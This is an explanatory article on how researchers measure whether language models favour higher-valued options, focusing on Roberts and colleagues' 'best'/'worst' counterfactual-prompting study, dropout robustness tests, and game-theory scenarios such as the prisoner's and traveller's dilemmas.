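# Do Language Models Prefer the Option with the Higher Stated Value? Evidence from "Best" and "Worst" Tests

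## How a preference can be read from a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it estimates the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Chatbots run on these models, and people now also use them to grade answers, buy products and divide up money, all of which require the model to favour one option over another. A simple way to test how a model does this is to attach a payoff to each option and see which one it favours. A model has a value-based preference if it rates or chooses options in the order of their payoffs.

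The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "an agent prefers X to Y". By a long-standing convention, the same symbol (A ≻ B) means both "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A", so anything that prefers 20 points to 5 in this sense must also rate the 5 as worse. Measuring a language model's output cannot settle whether it can have subjective evaluations. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) calls a model's probabilities over a set of options its "belief" without taking a position on whether models believe anything. "Preference" can likewise refer to a pattern in a model's output.

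### From scores to probabilities

At each step the model produces a raw score for every token, called a logit. A formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. If only two tokens matter and their scores are 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token gets a probability of about 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at temperature 0.5. Near temperature zero, the model outputs it almost every time. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gap between the scores.

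*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that economists have long used the same formula to describe people whose choices are partly noisy. Economists have to infer a person's underlying scores from their choices, but researchers can read the scores directly from an open-weight model, whose internal parameters are public.

### Three options and three readings

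*Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?* (Roberts, Moore and Fisher, 2024) studied nineteen models. One of its prompts states that option A1 gives 5 points, A2 gives 10 and A3 gives 20, and ends with "A1 is". The researcher records the probability that the next word is "best", then repeats the prompt with "A2 is" and "A3 is" at the end. This method, which Roberts et al. call counterfactual prompting, changes only the option named and keeps the context and the word fixed. The result is p(e | c, s), the probability of evaluation word e given context c and option s.

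The three probabilities come from three separate prompts, so they need not add up to one. All of them may be small, since many words other than "best" could follow "A1 is". The preference is read from their relative sizes.

Four features of this prompt recur throughout the evidence. The stated value is the payoff the prompt assigns to an option, here 5, 10 or 20 points. The evaluation word is "best", or "worst" in a companion test. The label is the option's name, and the position is its place in the prompt. In the version just described, A3 has the highest stated value, the highest-numbered label and the last position.

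A preference can also be read from the option the model picks when the prompt asks it to choose, but a pick gives less detail than a probability. Sun and Zhang illustrate this with a model that always outputs its most likely token and chooses between two brands of nappies, Pampers and Huggies. If Pampers cuts its price and the probability of choosing Pampers rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the recorded choice switches from Huggies to Pampers, although the probability has barely changed. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.49 instead, the recorded choice stays with Huggies despite the much larger change.

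Researchers can often see only a model's picks, because the companies behind many leading models do not expose the scores. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, noted that OpenAI had removed access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Researchers usually work around this by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Sun and Zhang prove that, if the model samples in proportion to its probabilities, the share of answers converges on the average probability, but this may take many answers. With a hundred answers from an evenly divided model, the standard error is five percentage points, which is far too large to distinguish 0.49 from 0.51.

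Finally, the model can state a number, such as a score out of ten or the most that a buyer should pay. Numbers show how far apart the options are as well as their order, and collecting them requires no access to the model's internals. But the model composes the number in answer to a question, and its answer may differ from its internal probabilities. Hu and Levy illustrate the difference with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can directly measure the probability that "are" comes next, or can ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that answered perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways, but this is not guaranteed. Likewise, the probability of "best" after "A3 is" and the answer to "Which option is best?" are related but not interchangeable measurements.

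### Comparing two orders

To find out whether "best" becomes likelier as stated value rises, researchers commonly use Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It replaces each quantity with its rank and measures how well the two sets of ranks agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse. When no two items tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The probabilities below are invented; rank 1 is the lowest.

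| Option | Stated value (rank) | Probability of "best" (rank) | Probability of "worst" (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 (1) | 0.02 (1) | 0.06 (3) |
| A2 | 10 (2) | 0.05 (3) | 0.03 (2) |
| A3 | 20 (3) | 0.04 (2) | 0.01 (1) |

For "best", the rank differences are 0, −1 and 1. Their squares sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. For "worst", the differences are −2, 0 and 2. Their squares sum to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1. The imaginary model ranks the options perfectly with "worst" but swaps the top two with "best". Both correlations still have the right sign, which is what Roberts and colleagues require of a model that is self-consistent across evaluation words. The positive word should become more likely, and the negative word less likely, as stated value rises.

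Because ρ uses only ranks, a lead of 0.0001 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. With only three items and no ties, ρ can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), and a model that ordered the options at random would score 1 on one prompt in six, on average. Pooling many prompts helps. Stated values then repeat, so tied items share their average rank, and ρ is the ordinary correlation computed on those ranks.

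### Why one question is not enough

A model could score ρ = 1 in the running example without using the points. It would do so if it gave "best" the highest probability after the name A3, a lower one after A2 and the lowest after A1, perhaps because of how such names occur in its training text. A model biased towards whatever comes last in the prompt could score just as well.

The remedy is to test all six ways of assigning 5, 10 and 20 points to the three labels. Across these assignments, the model that chooses by name has correlations of 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1, which average zero. The same reasoning applies to position, so Roberts and colleagues combined the six assignments with the six possible orders of the labels, giving 36 prompts. Any correlation that remains across all 36 cannot come from a simple preference for a name or position.

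The correlation between "best" and the payoff could still come from a tendency to favor large numbers. However the options are shuffled, the figure 20 is both the largest number in the prompt and the highest payoff. The "worst" test checks for one form of this tendency. If a model made any emphatic word more likely after the largest number, it would raise "worst" along with "best", and the correlation for "worst" would be positive instead of negative. A model that passes both tests at least associates the larger payoff with "best" and the smaller one with "worst", though this may not amount to more than knowing which number is larger.

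All these checks rest on a requirement from the theory of rational choice that a preference between options should not depend on how they are described. Tversky and Kahneman call this the principle of invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). In one of their examples, a patient should choose the same treatment whether they read that 90 of 100 people survive an operation or that 10 of 100 die, because the facts are the same. The paper also describes the principle of dominance, which says that a person should choose an option over another if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all others. The worse option is called a dominated option.

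*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) distinguishes two kinds of invariance. Description invariance means that the wording of the options should not matter. Procedure invariance means that the method of asking should not matter either, so choosing between two things and pricing them should put them in the same order. Slovic wrote that if different methods produce different orders, it is hard to say in what sense the preference exists.

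Some changes to a prompt should change the model's answer. Replacing "best" with "worst" should reverse it, while reordering the options should have no effect. A test is informative only if the researcher knows beforehand whether the change should affect the answer.

### What researchers can observe

Word probabilities, as in the running example, show how strongly a model associates an evaluation word with each option. A similar idea can be applied to a model's plain answers by asking which option is better and which is worse. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) compute two scores. The first is the share of pairs on which the model's judgement stays the same when the order of the items is swapped. The second, negation invariance, is the share on which the model's answer to the negated question is the opposite of its answer to the original. Three imaginary models choosing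 between an option worth 5 points and one worth 20 show why both scores are useful.

| Imaginary model | "Better?", 5 printed first | "Better?", 20 printed first | "Worse?", 5 printed first | "Worse?", 20 printed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows stated value | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Picks the larger number | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Picks whatever comes first | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

A model that always picks the larger number will choose the same option when the order of the options is swapped, but it will also choose that option when the question changes from "which is better?" to "which is worse?" Asking only the first question would never reveal this inconsistency. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, extend the reversal to whole lists, where a ranking from most to least favoured should be the reverse of one from least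 to most favoured.

Reversing a question can show that something other than value affected the answer, but not what it was. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) observes that in a yes/no question, a single token carries the verdict, the answer word and the printed position of that word. A crossed design separates these factors by testing every combination of them. It is built from flip pairs, each consisting of two forms of one question that differ in a single factor. Suppose a model picks the 20-point option with probability 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. Huang's arithmetic, devised for moral dilemmas, splits this into a part due to the option, 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5, and a part due to the position, 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A model that always picked the first option would score 0 for option and 1 for position, and these scores would be reversed for a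 model that always picked the 20-point option.

Studies of choice give the model options and record which one it chooses. Some allow only a single token as the answer. For example, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) had models reply with only the number of the morally worse situation, and presented each pair in both orders. As a control, Buchanan and Foster offer the same investment under both labels. Each label should then receive half of the probability, so any excess is due to the label or its position. Other studies are closer to ordinary decisions. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a shopping agent selects a product from a screenshot, and a regression estimates how much price, rating and position each affect its choice.

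Most of these choices have no consequences for the model, which never receives the 20 points. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) calls answers of this kind stated preferences and reserves "revealed" for designs in which the model must perform the task it chose. Buchanan and Foster, however, call a single-token answer a revealed preference.

Prices test procedure invariance most directly, because they imply a preference order that can be checked against choices. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) gives the standard human case, a choice between a certain 14 and an even chance of 30. A person is also asked what sure amount would be worth as much as the gamble. An answer below 14 implies that the person prefers the certain 14, and an answer above 14 implies that they prefer the gamble.

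*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies the idea to language models by asking them two kinds of question about a described user. One asks for the most the user would pay for a single item. The other names two offers and asks how much the price of one would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them. If a model answers that the user would pay at most $30 for one item and $50 for another, and both sell at the same price, it should also answer that the user would be indifferent if the second item cost $20 more.

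## The nineteen-model experiment with "best" and "worst"

Roberts and colleagues came to the question from robotics. A person helping someone move a heavy box can decide how hard and in which direction to push without detailed instructions, because both people have similar ideas about how to move a box. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could supply a robot with preferences of this kind, and whether those preferences would remain stable under small variations. They started with the easiest case, in which the prompt states how many points each option is worth. Fan and others had already found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured higher-valued options in the dictator game, where one player decides how to divide a sum of money. Roberts and colleagues tested a much wider range of models, all of them open.

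Roberts and colleagues released a first version of the paper in April 2024, and the final version appeared at a workshop on language-model agents in Vienna in July 2025. The nineteen models range from fewer than 100 million to more than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The newest model the paper names, Google's Gemma, came out in early 2024, so the results come from models that are now several generations old.

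### One question in 36 arrangements

The experiment measures p(e | c, s), the probability of the evaluation word after "A1 is", "A2 is" or "A3 is". A single run gives both p("best" | c, A1) and p("worst" | c, A1).

Most researchers measure preference the other way round, by ending the prompt with something like "The best option is" and comparing the probabilities of the names A1, A2 and A3. This cloze test measures p(s | c). Roberts and colleagues object that some names are more common than others. As an invented example, suppose A1, A2 and A3 have probabilities of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.002 before the model reads any points. If the points leave the first unchanged, multiply the second by 1.5 and double the third, the results are 0.006, 0.0045 and 0.004. A1 still has the highest probability, although the points raised A3's probability the most.

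Counterfactual prompting avoids this problem by comparing the same word's probability in different prompts. The researchers liken this to an electrical engineering technique in which measuring the difference between two wires cancels the interference they share and leaves the signal.

The argument is right about how common "best" is in general, but "best" may still be more likely after some names than others. In English, "A1" is also an informal term for first-rate, so a model might assign a higher probability to "A1 is best" than to "A3 is best" regardless of the options' points. Counterfactual prompting alone cannot remove this kind of label effect, so the researchers also shuffled the prompt.

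Each of the 36 prompts has three possible endings, so a model goes through 108 evaluations for each evaluation word. Each label is paired with each value exactly 12 times. A model that responded only to the label might give "best" a probability of 0.01 after A1, 0.02 after A2 and 0.06 after A3. Its average probability over the 36 evaluations of a 5-point option would be 0.03, because each label appears in 12 of them. The 10-point and 20-point options would have the same mix of probabilities, so the correlation between value and probability over all 108 evaluations would be zero.

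The same reasoning applies to position, because each value also appears equally often in first, second and third place. It also applies to preferences that depend on both label and position, because each of the 27 combinations of label, position and value occurs four times. For example, a model that favours A3 only when A3 comes last would still score zero.

### The pass marks

For "best", Roberts and colleagues counted a model as having a value-based preference if the correlation between probability and points was 0.3 or higher, a threshold they took from a statistics textbook for the behavioural sciences. For "worst", the correlation has to be negative, which on the same scale means −0.3 or lower. A model that meets both conditions is self-consistent across evaluation words.

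The researchers describe a correlation of 0.3 as "significant", but statistical significance depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the correlation. Here, a model that ordered the three options at random in every prompt would reach 0.3 less than 1% of the time, because its average correlation over 36 prompts would have an expected value of zero and a standard error of about 0.12. But 0.3 is a low threshold for the strength of the relationship. A model could rank the options perfectly in 11 of the 36 prompts, rank them at random in the other 25, and still average about 0.3. Passing therefore means that the points have some influence on the word, but not that the model reliably puts the options in the right order.

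Testing with "worst" as well rules out some models that would pass on "best" alone. The numbers in this table are again invented, and each is an average over the 36 prompts.

| Stated value | Model A, "best" | Model A, "worst" | Model B, "best" | Model B, "worst" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 10 points | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| 20 points | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.012 |

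The two models give identical results for "best". For "worst", Model A's probability falls as the points rise, while Model B's probability triples, so only Model A is self-consistent.

### Five of the nineteen models pass on "best"

Five of the nineteen models (26%) showed a value-based preference before the researchers switched off any units: Upstage's Solar, Mistral AI's Mistral, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama-2 and Microsoft's Phi-2. Roberts and colleagues called this number surprisingly small, and it is, given that the prompt states the points and the options differ in nothing else.

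Four of those five were also self-consistent, with "worst" becoming less likely as the points rose. The fifth, Phi-2, passed the "best" test but failed the "worst" test. A model can fail the "worst" test because "worst" becomes more likely as the points rise, as in Model B, or because the points hardly affect how likely it is.

Among models that passed the first test, the preference survived the change of word in four out of five cases (80%). Because the sample is so small, the exact 95% confidence interval, which is the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 28% to 99%. If only 28% of such models were self-consistent, four or more successes in five would still occur about one time in forty. Tossing a coin for each model would produce at least four successes 19% of the time. For five out of nineteen, the interval runs from 9% to 51%.

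Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they are based on the assumption that the models are independent draws from some larger collection. The researchers did not choose the nineteen at random, and several are related. According to Roberts and colleagues, Mistral is a development of Llama-2, and Solar has Llama-2's architecture and started training with Mistral's weights (the learned parameters). If Solar and Mistral count as one case, three of four cases were self-consistent, and the interval widens to 19–99%.

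Each correlation is based on 108 evaluations, and repeating them with the same prompts and the same unperturbed model would give the same probabilities. The uncertainty is about other models rather than these five, since the experiment cannot establish how often models of this kind are self-consistent in general.

### Switching off units

The researchers next tested whether the preferences were stable, using PopulationLM, a free tool they had built with another colleague. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2023) compares an experiment on one language model to a psychology study with one participant, because the result might be typical or a fluke. Training dozens of models from scratch would cost too much, so PopulationLM makes altered copies of an existing one.

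It does so with dropout, a method that randomly sets to zero some of the numbers that units in a neural network pass to later layers. At a rate of 0.1, each number has a one-in-ten chance of being set to zero. Standard implementations divide the remaining numbers by 0.9 to keep the average the same, so a unit that would have passed on 1.8 passes on either 0 or 2.

Dropout began as a training technique to stop networks from relying too much on particular combinations of units. Some researchers also apply it to finished models to estimate how uncertain an answer is, usually drawing a new random selection of units to drop for every run. PopulationLM instead keeps each selection, or mask, fixed, so copy 7 lacks the same units in all 108 evaluations. If the mask changed between "A1 is" and "A3 is", a difference between the two probabilities could come from the mask rather than the option. With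 fixed masks, each copy has its own correlation between "best" and the points, which researchers can compare with the unperturbed model's correlation.

In their 2023 paper, Roberts and colleagues recommend a dropout rate of 0.1 and a population of 50 copies. Two earlier groups had found that 0.1 worked best for discouraging poorly supported answers. Roberts and colleagues tried rates up to 0.8 but found no benefit in going above 0.1, and all the correlations they were studying disappeared above 0.5. They chose 50 copies as a compromise between statistical precision and the amount of computation required. The preference experiment also used 50 copies, which makes 5,400 evaluations per word for each model, but the published account does not give the dropout rate.

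Before turning to preferences, the researchers had tried the tool on nine older models from the BERT, GPT and RoBERTa families, the largest with 355 million parameters. One experiment tested whether models follow human judgments of typicality, such as the broad agreement that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers named an item in the prompt and measured the probability of its category, much as they later measured the probability of "best" after each option. More typical items made the category more likely in every model and in nearly every category, but the overall correlation was weaker in the dropout populations than in the unperturbed models.

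Another experiment looked at structural priming, the tendency to reuse the grammar of a preceding sentence. GPT-2 and RoBERTa models assigned a sentence a higher probability after one with the same structure. But a sentence with the same meaning and a different structure raised the probability 93% to 98% as much, so little of the effect can be attributed to grammar. Roberts and colleagues concluded from the two experiments that studies of single models tend to overstate how far language models behave like people. For priming, at least, the evidence of overstatement came mostly from the extra control sentence, which would have been just as useful with a single model.

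In the preference experiment, a model is brittle if the unperturbed version has a value-based preference but its population of 50 dropout copies does not. Roberts and colleagues found that Solar and Mistral were stable and that Gemma and Llama-2 were brittle. They do not say how many of the copies must lose the preference for a model to count as brittle.

The summary table published by Roberts and colleagues appears to show the opposite. Its last column, headed "Stable", has ticks for Gemma and Llama-2 and crosses for Solar and Mistral. But they describe Solar and Mistral as stable in the caption directly above the table, in the discussion below it, and in the abstract of the paper's first version. The marks would make sense under the heading "Brittle", so most likely someone changed the heading without changing the marks.

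| Model | "Best" rises with points | "Worst" falls with points | Mark under "Stable" | Corrected reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | Yes | Yes | Cross | Stable |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | Cross | Stable |
| Gemma | Yes | Yes | Tick | Brittle |
| Llama-2 | Yes | Yes | Tick | Brittle |
| Phi-2 | Yes | No | Cross | Stable, if the whole column is inverted |

Anyone who reads only the table will identify the wrong two models. The correction also makes Phi-2's results look odd, because if the whole column is inverted, its preference on "best" persists under dropout even though it fails on "worst".

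Two of the nineteen models (11%) therefore passed everything, with an exact confidence interval of 1% to 33%. Two of the four self-consistent models were stable, with an interval of 7% to 93%. Roberts and colleagues list as a main finding that most large models are brittle. By their definition, only a model with a value-based preference can be brittle, and the corrected table has two brittle models out of five.

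### Is dropout a fair test?

At a silencing rate of 0.1, a behaviour's survival seems to depend mostly on whether it has a backup. A behaviour that depends on a single unit survives in about 90% of the copies. One that needs all of seven particular units survives in about 48% (0.9⁷), and one that either of two units can produce alone survives in 99%. These figures ignore the disturbance from all the other silenced units. They only partly support the idea behind the test, which is that a behaviour that depends on a few units is easier to disrupt than one spread over many.

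Some evidence suggests that dropout picks out well-supported behaviour. When Roberts and colleagues raised the dropout rate in their typicality experiment, categories with little training data lost their correlation sooner than categories with plenty of it. We would expect this if better-learned patterns have more support in the network.

However, those older models were trained with dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) notes that the developers of BERT and GPT-2 used a dropout rate of 0.1, the rate PopulationLM recommends, while the developers of LLaMA, the forerunner of Llama-2, reported using none. Dropout helps most when a network sees the same data many times and might memorise it, but large language models now typically go through their training data once. The study trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia with and without dropout,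 and the versions without it did better at predicting text and on tests of grammar and question answering. Developers of large models therefore have good reason to omit dropout. If they do, a dropout population puts the model in a condition absent from its training.

Dropout can do noticeable damage even at a very low rate. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) note that the Llama models have no dropout layers, so the mathematical justification for applying dropout to a finished model does not naturally carry over to them. When they tried it anyway on a set of commonsense questions, silencing 1% of the outputs in some of the later layers, accuracy fell from 70.11% to 67.50%. With a little random noise added to the units instead, accuracy was 70.83%. They suggest that noise blurs the information in a unit, while dropout deletes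 it.

Dropout can also reduce the accuracy of models that were trained with it. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, tested a different set of nineteen models, none with more than about 355 million parameters, on true-or-false versions of two standard tests. Ten of them were more accurate without dropout than with a rate of 0.1. The worst affected, a version of RoBERTa specialised in answering questions, dropped from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is no better than guessing. Dropout had impaired this model as a whole, so the result doesn't show that each fact it had learned was poorly supported.

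There is at least one contrary result. *Protein Language Model Zero-Shot Fitness Predictions are Improved by Inference-only Dropout* (2025) reports that adding dropout to a finished model improved its predictions about proteins, even when the model had been trained without dropout. However, the researchers used a gentler set-up, adding dropout only at one point, just after the input stage, and averaging the outputs of many runs. PopulationLM treats each copy as an individual and does no averaging.

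A failed dropout test is therefore hard to interpret. Gemma's preference for higher-valued options may be brittle, or Gemma may do badly on any task when units are missing. To tell these apart, one could give the same 50 copies another easy task, such as continuing a well-known phrase, and see whether they fail at that too. Roberts and colleagues report no such control. In 2023 they argued that missing a real effect matters less than finding a false one, because a miss is unlikely to do harm. That is sensible when the aim is to avoid exaggerated claims about human-like models. But calling a preference brittle is also a claim, and a failed test would support it even if the preference was real and dropout happened to destroy it.

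A pass is easier to interpret. If "best" still follows the points in copies of Mistral with random units missing, the pattern is robust to that kind of damage, however the model was trained. But dropout alters the model while the prompt stays fixed, so a pass doesn't show whether the pattern is also robust to the changes a robot would meet, such as people phrasing the same request in different ways. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that a different framing could affect their results.

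### Model size and sensitivity to labels

Larger models showed a stronger preference for higher-valued options. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a model may need to reach a certain size before it can learn such a preference from human text. They also suggest that size alone is not enough, which is well supported because size did not prevent brittleness in Gemma and Llama-2. The need for a minimum size is harder to establish with nineteen existing models, since larger models also tend to be newer and trained on more text. The paper's conclusion mentions the amount of training text alongside size.

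They also measured how much the labels mattered, using the Kruskal–Wallis test. It ranks all the probabilities from lowest to highest and compares the average rank for each label. With 108 evaluations, 36 per label, the average rank overall is 54.5, and a model that ignores labels will have averages close to that for A1, A2 and A3. The test statistic is

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × Σ nᵢ(R̄ᵢ − R̄)²

where N is the total number of evaluations, nᵢ the number for label i, R̄ᵢ that label's average rank and R̄ the overall average. If the three labels had average ranks of 44.5, 54.5 and 64.5, H would be about 7.3. Differences that large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time in a model that ignored labels, so the p-value is 0.025. The more sensitive a model is to labels, the higher its H and the lower its p-value.

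Roberts and colleagues report that smaller models tended to be more sensitive to labels, and they give correlations with model size of 0.39 for the unperturbed models and 0.06 for the dropout populations. A positive correlation between size and H would mean that larger models are more sensitive, which contradicts the finding. The 0.39 would fit if they correlated size with the p-value, or if they reported the strength of the correlation without its direction. They do not specify which.

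The result is also weak. If each of the nineteen models supplies one data point, the 95% interval around 0.39 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, so there may be no relationship. The authors repeat in their conclusion the idea that small models go by superficial features such as labels. This is plausible but needs better evidence.

The researchers infer from the drop to 0.06 that dropout tends to remove the parts of a network that respond to labels, which would make the populations less superficial than the originals. But 0.06 measures how label sensitivity varies with model size, not how much sensitivity there is. The relationship with size would disappear if dropout made all the models indifferent to labels, made them all equally sensitive, or added enough noise to hide the pattern. To support their inference, the researchers would need to compare each model's label sensitivity directly with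 that of its own copies.

### Why Solar and Mistral?

Roberts and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the two stable models. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens as they process the current one. In sliding-window attention, each layer can draw on only a fixed number of preceding tokens, so information from further back has to pass through the tokens in between, one layer at a time. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this forces a model to spread information over more units, so it loses less when some of them become inactive.

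Mistral has sliding-window attention. Solar does not, but it uses weights from Mistral that were trained with sliding-window attention. The paper also argues that the amount of training text does not explain the results, because Gemma was trained on about four times as much text as Llama-2 and was more brittle.

The evidence effectively comes from one family of models, because Solar started from Mistral's weights. Solar could also have inherited anything else that set Mistral apart, such as the effects of its training data. A proper test would train two models that differ only in their attention and then compare their dropout populations. Roberts and colleagues did not do this, and they describe their reasoning as inconclusive.

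Roberts and colleagues also tested the four self-consistent models on the prisoner's dilemma, using the same two evaluation words. There appears to be no published replication of the points experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. A replication would take little work or computing time, because the code is public and the full set of experiments, including the games, took them about five hours on a single graphics processor.

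## Two evaluation words in the prisoner's and traveller's dilemmas

In the points test, each option has one fixed value. Often an option's value depends on what somebody else does, so Roberts and colleagues then tested the four self-consistent models (Solar, Mistral, Gemma and Llama-2) on two classic problems from game theory. Each prompt describes a situation with two options. The researchers measured "best" and "worst" as before, with rearranged labels and 50 dropout copies of each model.

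### One preference from two words

For each word, every copy supplies a pair of probabilities, one per option. A Wilcoxon test, which works on ranks, checks whether the copies tend to give the word a higher probability after one option than after the other. If "best" is significantly more likely after option L than after option M, the model has a preference for L. If "worst" is significantly more likely after L, the model has an anti-preference for L, which counts in favour of M. The researchers combine the two results like this:

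| "Best" is more likely after | "Worst" is more likely after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L | M | Strong preference for L |
| L | No significant difference | Partial preference for L |
| No significant difference | M | Partial preference for L |
| No significant difference | No significant difference | Indifference |
| L | L | Indifference |

Swapping L and M gives the other four of the nine possible cases.

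The idea of letting preference and anti-preference vary separately comes from Pythagorean fuzzy preference relations, a method for group decisions. It records support for an option and opposition to it as two numbers, which need not add up to one. This makes sense for some human choices, such as when a patient is sure which of two unpleasant treatments is the worst but hesitates to call the other the best. But the standard definition of preference covers both "better" and "worse", so a model that orders the options on only one word has met half of the requirement.

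A partial preference is also much more likely to arise by chance. If the copies had no tendency either way, and the two tests were independent and used the usual 5% threshold, exactly one word would give a significant result in 9.5% of comparisons. Both words would give significant results that agreed in only 0.125%.

The last row of the table loses useful information. An option that mentions death might make both "best" and "worst" more likely, just because dramatic text tends to contain superlatives. The researchers would record this failure of self-consistency as indifference, the same as if the model had shown no difference on either word. Whether a model counts as indifferent also depends on the number of copies, since a test with 500 copies could detect a slight tendency that a test with 50 would miss.

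The published paper contains two slips in its description of the method. It defines anti-preference using the positive evaluation word, so the same inequality would establish both a preference for L and one for M. Roberts and colleagues correctly used the negative word in the first version.

The other slip could affect the results. The paper names the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is for two independent groups, but the data are paired because each copy rates both options. The right test is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the difference within each copy. Suppose the probability of "best" ranges from 0.01 to 0.10 across the copies, but every copy gives it 0.001 more after L than after M. The signed-rank test would easily detect this because all 50 differences have the same sign, but the rank-sum test would miss it because 0.001 is tiny compared with the spread between copies. The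 researchers describe their null hypothesis in terms of a single group under two treatments, which fits the signed-rank test, so they may have run the right test and written the wrong name. If they did run the rank-sum test, some of the partial preferences and indifference below could be strong preferences that it missed.

### Sharing an air conditioner and a life-support system

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each choose to stay silent or betray the other. In the paper's version, both serve two months if both stay silent and three if both betray. If only one betrays, that one goes free and the other serves five. Each suspect serves less time by betraying, whatever the other does, so two self-interested suspects will both betray and serve three months each, even though they would have served only two if both had stayed silent. Mutual betrayal is the Nash equilibrium, an outcome in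 which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

A language model has probably seen many discussions of this game in training, so the researchers disguised it. In the low-stakes version, the narrator shares an air conditioner with a roommate, and each must decide whether to use it. In the high-stakes version, two people in space share a life-support system.

| Narrator | Other person | Air conditioner | Life support |
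|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it | Uses it | Warm | Lives 2 years |
| Uses it | Does not use it | Cold | Lives 10 years |
| Does not use it | Uses it | Hot | Dies tomorrow |
| Does not use it | Does not use it | Cool | Lives 4 years |

The air-conditioner prompt adds that the narrator wants to be cold and does not want to be hot or warm. Using the air conditioner corresponds to betrayal and not using it to cooperation.

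In the air conditioner scenario, Solar, Mistral and Llama-2 strongly preferred to cooperate. "Best" was more likely after the option of not using the air conditioner, and "worst" after the option of using it. Gemma showed no clear preference on either word, which Roberts and colleagues attributed to its brittleness. But Llama-2 was also brittle, and its preference was as clear as those of the two stable models.

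With life support at stake, all four models had a partial preference for self-interest. For Solar and Mistral, "worst" was more likely after the cooperative option, but "best" was not significantly more likely after the selfish one. Roberts and colleagues compare this to a person who doesn't want to shorten someone else's life but can't accept trusting a stranger with their own.

The wording of the prompt offers a simpler explanation. Only the cooperative option comes with the words "die tomorrow", and the prompt later adds "I do not want to die." A model could associate "worst" with that option without taking the other person into account, and the prompt has no equally striking words that would lead it to associate "best" with the selfish option.

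The two scenarios differ in more than their stakes. The air-conditioner version describes its outcomes in words, and mutual restraint naturally seems the best result for the pair. The life-support version gives its outcomes in years. Mutual restraint there gives the two people eight years in total, whereas they would have ten if one used the system and the other died. A model that compared only the totals might therefore favour cooperation less. The change in preference could come from any of these differences.

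### Claiming 99 or 100 dollars

The economist Kaushik Basu devised the traveller's dilemma in 1994. In Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*, an airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two passengers, Lucy and Pete. The manager doesn't know what the antiques are worth, so he asks each passenger to write down a price between 2 and 100 dollars without consulting the other. If the prices match, both receive that amount. If they differ, the passenger who wrote the lower price receives that price plus 2 dollars, and the other receives the lower price minus 2 dollars.

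Claiming 99 is never worse than claiming 100 and is sometimes better. If Pete claims 100, Lucy gets 100 by matching him and 101 by claiming 99. If Pete claims 99, she gets 97 by claiming 100 and 99 by claiming 99. If he claims 50, she gets 48 either way. Claiming 100 is therefore dominated. Once both players rule it out, 98 dominates 99 for the same reason. Repeating this reasoning leads to the Nash equilibrium, where each player claims 2 dollars.

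People seldom go that far. In *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005) put the problem to members of the Game Theory Society. Very few played the equilibrium, and a fifth made the fully cooperative claim. Jesse Roberts, the lead researcher on the language-model study, had earlier proposed that people are unsure whether 99 is better than 100, so the chain of eliminations never properly starts. A larger penalty should make them more certain that 99 is better.

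Roberts and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models by comparing claims of 99 and 100, first with a penalty of 2 dollars and then with a penalty of 20 dollars. Solar and Mistral were indifferent at the low penalty and partially preferred 99 at the high one. The researchers see this as support for the explanation of human behaviour.

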